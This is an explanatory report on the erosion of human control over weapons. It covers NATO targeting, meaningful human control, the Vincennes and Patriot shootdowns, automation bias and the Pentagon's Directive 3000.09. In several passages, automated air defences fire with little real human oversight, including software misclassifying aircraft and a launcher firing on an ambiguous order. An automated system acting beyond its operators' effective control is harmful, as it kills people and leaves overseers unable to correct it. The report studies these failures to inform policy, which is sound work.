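# The erosion of human control over weapons as AI autonomy and human-machine teaming grow

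## What it means for a person to control a weapon

People control a weapon when they can decide what it attacks, limit what it does, and answer for the result. For decades, armed forces have used machines that detect and fire at targets on their own, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. They are now making a much wider range of weapons, and the software they use to plan attacks, better able to perceive, adapt and communicate. Some also practise human-machine teaming, organising people and automated systems into one fighting unit and giving each the tasks it does better.

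States have debated the consequences of autonomy in weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations treaty. Campaigners and many governments fear that people are losing control over the use of force. Others, including some military specialists, reply that control is only moving from the moment of attack to earlier design, planning and tasking. Both sides compare new weapons with older practice, so an ordinary air strike is a good starting point.

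### A conventional air strike

NATO forces plan strikes in a six-phase cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this cycle, drawing on doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with over fifty practitioners. The cycle starts when NATO's governing council decides that force is necessary and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns this political guidance into military objectives, and every later target has to serve one of them.

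Intelligence staff look for targets by studying something like an enemy's air defences as a system to find the parts whose loss would matter most, which can take months. They also check that their information is still correct and that a building is used for what they think it is. By some estimates, intelligence makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Working groups go over the candidates, and a board that includes legal and political advisers presents them to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

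Specialists match a weapon to each approved target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The commander weighs that estimate, gives the final approval and assigns the target to a unit. The unit's planners then go through similar steps in more detail.

In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes a bombing mission that the pilot joins late. An F-16 is to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, the expected civilian harm, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. The job is then mostly navigation. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. In that weather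 the pilot will typically never see the target. The pilot also doesn't gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis at any point. Even the assessment afterwards may establish little more than where the bomb landed, and other people have to find out what it did.

Ekelhof chose a case in which the pilot has unusually little to decide, because the target is fixed, the staff have had time to prepare, and the risk to civilians is low. When a target appears unexpectedly, the same steps happen faster, and the pilot's role in keeping the attack lawful may be very different. The pilot may also know less, sometimes not even what type of target it is.

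Ekelhof concludes that control over a modern strike is spread across many people, and that whether the pilot has it may be the wrong question. This is a persuasive description of practice, but the F-16 pilot's position still differs from that of someone who launches an autonomous weapon. In the pilot's case, people chose this compound and estimated the harm around it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe the difference in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when switching it on, exactly what it will strike, where or when.

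Newer software has sped up parts of the cycle but has not connected them all into a single system. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, describes linking any sensor to any decision-maker and any weapon as still "more a guiding vision than an operational reality".

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Distinction means that they may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian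 harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so Boulanin and colleagues treat proportionality as a value judgement that a person has to make about a particular situation.

### Command, control and mission command

In the phrase "command and control", command is the authority and responsibility for an attack, held by a commander who is often far from the weapon. Control is the practical means of getting the intended result, such as orders, reports, radio links and the chance to correct a mistake. A commander can be fully answerable for an attack but have very little control over it, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how little control is acceptable.

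Armies sometimes loosen control on purpose. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. NATO targeting works partly this way, in that the commander manages the objectives and target list centrally while the air, land and sea components plan and carry out the attacks. Such delegation works only if subordinates understand the purpose well enough to act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. People can fail at this too, and Ekelhof quotes a warning in American air force doctrine that staff caught up in daily details can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

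A commander can delegate a task to an autonomous weapon, as to a subordinate, but the weapon cannot exercise a subordinate's judgement. A lieutenant sent to destroy a vehicle can see that the crew is trying to surrender and hold fire, even if nobody foresaw the situation. An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensor data match a target profile, the stored description of what counts as a target. Engineers might program it to recognise a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that this would not restore the human ability to adapt to circumstances, or to show mercy where the law does not demand it.

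### Three American categories and the "loop"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The operator is the person who launches, supervises or steers the weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is called operator-supervised if the operator can watch it and stop an engagement.

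Academic writers more often talk about a decision "loop". A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person decides, and on the loop if the weapon will attack unless that person steps in. A person is out of the loop if the weapon finds and attacks targets without oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to operator-supervised ones.

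The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is only rough, because it depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group." The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The American definitions leave it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If they may, a weapon classed as semi-autonomous is doing a fair amount of the target selection.

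The category also depends on how an armed force chooses to use the weapon. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. If an armed force dropped that requirement, the same drone could count as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

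Being in the loop can also mean quite different things. Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scale on which, at one end, a person deliberates about the target before any use of force. Further along, the person chooses from a list the system has drawn up, or approves a target the system has picked. At the far end, the person can only veto. They add that where choosing or approving is a formality, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, similarly argues that a person placed at the end of an automated process may be there only to reassure, with no real effect on the decision.

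American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require constant manual control. Since 2022, the British government has called for "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners and many states want a more specific standard for what the person must know and be able to do.

### Meaningful human control

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British arms-control group Article 36, first proposed the term "meaningful human control". The British government had just promised that weapons would always be under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and had argued that this could be lawful. Article 36 objected that the promise meant little until the government said what control consisted of. The group observed that a human sets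 some parameters for every weapon, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

Article 36 initially called for information, action and accountability in each individual attack. The operator and those who plan the attack need to know about the target area, why each target was proposed, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to take a positive step to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need timely thought. In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) added requirements for predictable, reliable and transparent technology and a potential for timely intervention.

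The F-16 pilot is hard to judge by this standard. Article 36 has also said that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without awareness of what is going on, is not control in any substantive sense, and the pilot does something close to that. But the 2013 proposal mentions attack planners alongside the operator, and if their knowledge counts, the strike probably meets the standard. The proposal gives no rule for combining knowledge spread across many people.

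In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply the missing theory. They begin with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat the weapon as part of that process and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

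Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. If children were at the target, the system would have to register them and then behave as the commander's reasons require. If there were none, it would have to register that too. Good performance in trials does not prove that a system can do this. In one example, software told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without an error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A weapon that recognises a type of truck has the same weakness wherever civilians drive that truck.

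Tracing means that someone in the chain of design and operation can be held responsible for what the system does, because that person properly understood the system and their part in it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Tracing is meant to prevent a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

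Neither condition requires an operator to make a decision at the moment of attack. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being in the loop is not sufficient. Their account is therefore compatible with the view that control can move to an earlier stage. But the move is demanding, because the weapon then has to keep responding correctly in situations its designers did not expect.

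Military and legal writers disagree about whether a judgement made beforehand can still be valid when the weapon strikes. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people kept the critical decisions about when and how to use them. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied recent battlefield experience and found that focusing only on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommends broader safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. Boulanin and colleagues also want safeguards at every stage, but insist that earlier involvement cannot substitute for control at the point of use. Whether an earlier judgement remains valid depends a great deal on the weapon and the place.

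### Four questions about an attack

Boulanin and colleagues argue that autonomy puts distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Their report also lists limits that can shorten this distance. Four questions drawn from the report provide a way to compare very different weapons.

To control a weapon, a person needs to be reasonably certain of its effects, which requires understanding both the weapon and the place where it will operate. They don't need an engineer's grasp of the software, only enough knowledge to predict what the weapon will do there. In the F-16 strike, the pilot knew little but the planners knew a lot, so any assessment of control has to consider what everyone who took part in the decision knew.

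A person's control over a weapon depends partly on how specifically they have approved what it will attack. A commander who approves a strike on a compound at given coordinates has approved one target, while one who approves releasing a weapon against anything in an area that fits a profile has approved attacks on objects that nobody has yet seen. Boulanin and colleagues therefore count the attack as beginning when the user activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from then on. A narrow profile is a good safeguard for things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, but a poor one for a bridge, which is a lawful target only in some circumstances.

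A person's control over a weapon depends partly on how much time passes between approval and impact, and how much can change in that time. A house can stop being a military objective when soldiers leave it, and the estimate of civilian harm can become wrong when civilians move in next door. An autonomous weapon may wait hours, days or months before it applies force. Older methods also involve delays, which is why targeting staff keep rechecking their intelligence. A weapon that examines its target just before impact could in principle respond to such changes better than a bomb sent to last week's coordinates. An hour's delay also matters less on an empty stretch of sea than in a town, where more can change.

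Could the person still stop the attack? The duty of precaution supposes that somebody can. In practice this takes a communication link that the enemy has not jammed, a delay short enough to be useful (it can run from milliseconds to minutes), and a person who is paying attention. Attention is expensive. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for the number of people that safe operation needs:

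N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload therefore needs three people. Most plans for autonomous weapons aim for the opposite, with one person in charge of many machines. The F-16 pilot could have changed their mind before the release, but they couldn't see the compound, so someone else would have had to give them a reason to do so.

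## What automated air defences showed about human supervision, 1988–2011

Crews on warships and at missile batteries were among the first people to supervise weapons that can pick and attack targets by themselves. Armed forces automated air defence early because people are too slow for much of it. An anti-ship missile can arrive seconds after launch, and a salvo of ballistic missiles can overwhelm a crew that has to approve every shot. Commanders also expected automation to endanger few civilians, because an incoming missile seemed easy to tell from an airliner.

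### How crew and machine divide the work

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the American systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun, a ship's last defence against a missile. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without a further order, though the crew can set it to hold fire. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based missile battery that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, have similar modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, compares the two systems' modes.

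| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies | Crew labels each radar track friend, unknown or hostile | Same |
| Software identifies | Separate rules, which the crew can switch on singly or together, label tracks | One automatic mode labels tracks |
| Software picks out threats, crew fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Software fires unless a person halts it | "Auto-Special", within limits the crew has set | Automatic mode |

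In the last row, both are operator-supervised autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's later definition.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and its software could reasonably take over after a single go-ahead because it would be fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace where misidentification is more likely, and its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence what the software does. Army guidance at first told crews not to use this mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away with great confidence in it.

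### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all roughly 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the episode from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship by mistake the year before, and intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack that weekend. Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats minutes before the airliner took off, and was still fighting them when its missiles hit the plane.

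Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and headed for Dubai inside its assigned air corridor. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as regional orders required for all aircraft coming out of Iran.

About three minutes later, the sailor in charge of identification read a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, which was all that Aegis recorded. The sailor's equipment picked up replies from one place at a time, and he had left it pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The code he read probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that tag on the large display. A sailor who checked the airline timetable found no matching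 flight, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this.

The ship repeatedly radioed warnings and got no answer. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off. At around 15 miles, the petty officer who kept the crew informed about air traffic began reporting that the aircraft was descending, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. The episode took about seven minutes, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four.

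The ship's consoles showed the correct altitude throughout. But the four large displays that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had a numerical read-out in front of him but did not check it. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier, partly because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

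The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the final report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, but still wanted the large displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry found no negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

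### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

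Much had gone wrong before that minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of identification check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified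 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

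An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight, and that the director, under pressure, either did not know or did not remember that the order would fire the interceptor. The standby rule therefore put a person in the loop but gave that person very little control.

Patriot did its main job well in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly one for every real missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was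 poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, and better transponders and communications.

### Why supervision fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of this twenty years earlier in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person also gets whatever tasks the designers could not automate. If the machine is faster than a person and processes more information, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person's skill also fades for lack of practice, although the situations that call for intervention are the unusual ones that need the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated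 systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep watching a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to ask anyone for sustained vigilance. But a failure to watch the screen doesn't explain the Tornado, because the Patriot crew saw the track and reacted fast. They didn't know enough about the surrounding airspace to have a reason to doubt the track.

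The loss of unpractised skill is easier to see. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". After 1991 the Army had also cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The Army's board of inquiry, quoted in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Vincennes crew had a related weakness, but it came from inexperience rather than lost skill. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence was new to the post and repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while a colleague requested a targeting radar more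 than twenty times before the system assigned one.

Patriot's organisational culture encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, by calling for "trusting the system without question". Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that developers did not fully fix the problem and oper ​ator training never covered it. He therefore puts much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders, whose decisions years earlier had made such an accident likely. Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

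A late handover makes each of these problems worse. People who have not been controlling a system are slower to notice that something is wrong, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly. A one-minute decision leaves almost no time for this. The F/A-18 case shows that a handover can go badly wrong even when the person has been warned, since the standby rule was meant to make somebody look again.

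Hawley writes that American air defences have long been required to have "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined and which in practice could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

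### Two services, similar machines

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's training and doctrine shape automation bias as much as the technology does. In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy instead has several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when Aegis could do this automatically, and its manuals warn them that equipment fails. The study calls the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. It finds that neither approach prevented disaster, and that a person in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

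The general point is convincing because the modes are so similar and the habits around them so different, but it explains the three shootdowns less well. They happened fifteen years apart under different conditions, and three events are too few to show which approach is safer. There is also little sign in the inquiry that anyone aboard Vincennes distrusted Aegis. The adviser trusted his colleagues and didn't look at the data. Navy doctrine might not have saved the Tornado. Under a 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews should send aircraft to look at a contact whose transponder does not reply, but assume that it is an enemy if time is short.

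### Would more automation have saved Flight 655?

The Vincennes case can also support giving machines more of the decision, because the computer's altitude data was right and the crew had it wrong. The inquiry itself remarked that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the system's data alone. One of the ship's automatic identification rules also supports this argument. It labelled aircraft as assumed enemies only if they were flying above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was at less than a quarter of that height and about a third of that speed.

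Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that it had, but Crowe's review for the U.S. Department of Defense states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. A civilian transponder code proved little, because an attacker could send one too. An automatic decision to fire would have depended on rules that people had written in advance, and the rules in the Gulf already treated all aircraft from Iran as presumed enemies. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted no differently if nobody had mentioned an F-14. Software following the same rules could also have fired on a climbing airliner. Patriot's software had accurate enough data on the Tornado's flight path but misclassified the aircraft because the criteria were too broad.

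The case for automating smaller tasks is much better. A display showing that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the false reports while Rogers was deciding, and left the decision with him. The lack of such a display is also a reason not to blame the crew alone. *Machine Failing* (2024) counts both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns among accidents caused partly by flaws in how military software was bought and developed.

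Giving people more control can also make a defence too slow. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required them to get its permission for each launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it was luck that no more missiles came. Hawley accepts the need for something close to full autonomy in a mass missile attack, provided that crews have learned from experience when they can trust the software and when they need to check it.

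## American policy and plans for human-machine teams, 2012–2023

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, when Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx had already been in service for decades. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, no other country had published such a detailed policy. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Over the same period, defence officials and the Army drew up plans for forces in which people and machines fight together. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, but which tasks people keep depends mostly on these plans.

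### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its 2023 replacement of the same name both require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not specify when anyone must exercise that judgment. Under the 2023 version, officials who review a new weapon check that its design allows for judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", so a decision made during planning seems to satisfy the rule.

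Under the definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Only the selection has to stay with a person, and even that rule is a little loose. A "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile may be unable to tell that target from a similar one, so a lot depends on how carefully the operator aims.

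Weapons in every category must finish an attack within a time consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. In 2023 the Pentagon added limits on the area of the attack, which Human Rights Watch welcomed. The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

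The armed services have to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After any software change, testers have to check that the safety features still work. Since 2023, they have also had to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's AI quickly. The services must certify that operators are trained, and make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy. Several of these duties address the failures behind the Patriot shootdowns.

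In its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon wrote that testing and other measures would "ensure" that the weapons worked as expected. In 2023 it changed this to providing "sufficient confidence" that they would, which Human Rights Watch considers weaker. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. But the Pentagon does not say how much confidence is sufficient.

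The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It allows even autonomous weapons that select people as targets, if senior officials approve them.

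Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior defence officials twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Laboratory research and field experiments do not need this approval.

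Some weapons are exempt, and the Pentagon widened the exemptions in 2023.

| Exempt use | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start selecting targets if it loses communications | Exempt if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt if the weapon does not select people as targets | Exempt against equipment, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
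| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt against equipment |
| Non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

The second row covers the usual uses of Patriot and Aegis. Breaking Defense interprets the new wording about networks to mean that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor can see what is happening. The directive does not go that far. It exempts only weapons designed so that an operator can intervene, and it does not say what should happen when the operator loses the link.

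The third row may matter more. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover a great deal, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could be given an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire it if the robot wandered near enemy tanks. The robot would be limited to targeting equipment rather than people, although tanks usually have people inside.

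Otherwise, the 2023 revision mostly made the procedure clearer. A one-page flowchart sets out the exemptions as a series of yes-or-no questions. A new working group, with members from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing, acquisition, AI and other offices, tells the services whether a weapon needs a review and supports the officials who carry it out. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the 2012 version had not explained how to start a review or whom to ask. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the changes were meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they now knew what they had to do.

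The revision is also more specific about when an approved weapon needs a new review. One is required if changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate rule still requires the services to review the legality of any such weapon they buy or modify.

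### A tank formation that scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons determines whether a weapon needs senior approval. This distinction matters in Just Security's example of a drone swarm, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt one by one for tanks that have scattered in the twenty minutes since scouts saw them.

The Pentagon used the term "specific target group" in 2012 without defining it. In 2023 it defined the term as a "discrete group of potential targets", which covers a tank formation. If an operator selects the formation and launches a swarm against it, the swarm counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, at least at launch.

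If the operator selected the formation, that target no longer exists once the tanks have scattered, and the swarm needs new instructions. But if the operator selected the individual tanks, each is still a selected target wherever it has gone. The definition allows both readings because it requires the group to be "discrete" but does not specify whether the group must stay together or how long a selection remains valid.

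The second reading also works only if the swarm can distinguish the tanks first sighted from others of the same model. It could do this if a sensor had tracked each tank since the first sighting. Otherwise the software will probably recognise only the model. A tank driving at 20 kilometres an hour could be nearly 7 kilometres away after twenty minutes, so the drones might have to search about 140 square kilometres, where they could also find tanks from other units. The 2023 definition does settle this case, because it states that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. A swarm that attacks any tank of the right model is therefore selecting its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

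A commander who wanted to continue could cite the rule about fire-and-forget missiles. If the scouts are sure there are no other tanks in the area, any tank the swarm finds is probably one of the originals, and the rule allows that sort of reasoning. But a missile's seeker usually searches a much smaller area for a much shorter time. The directive does not specify how large the area or how likely a mistake can be before the comparison no longer holds.

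Limits on time and area reduce the danger, because the commander can set a boundary and a deadline, and the swarm must stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within them. However, the enemy may be jamming the link the swarm would use to ask. The same limits also apply to autonomous weapons, so they do not determine whether the swarm is one. The 2012 rule for lost communications would not have settled this either, since the question is whether the operator had selected the individual tanks.

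The tanks are lawful targets in principle under either reading. But if the Pentagon approved the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon, no senior official has reviewed how it selects its own targets, and the directive forbids commanders to use it that way without specific approval. Just Security adds that if the swarm's attack then violated the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Treating the scattered tanks as new targets and having an operator confirm each one would be the cautious course, but the directive does not clearly require this.

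### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgement is or who decides. The United States has replied that the word is vague on purpose. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. It may also depend on what the weapon does, the time available to act and how the weapon might fail.

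The Patriot missile system's record supports the American reply, because no fixed rule would suit both a missile salvo and airspace full of friendly aircraft. Human Rights Watch prefers the standard of "meaningful human control", but that is also open to interpretation.

But the reply does not address who decides what is "appropriate". Reviewers decide for weapons that go through senior review, while exempt weapons are left to the ordinary acquisition process and the commanders who use them. Outsiders can see little of either. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, which could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified or that officials had granted waivers. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been through one. A flexible standard can still constrain an armed force if people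 can see how officials apply it to particular weapons, but without that information nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what "appropriate" means in practice.

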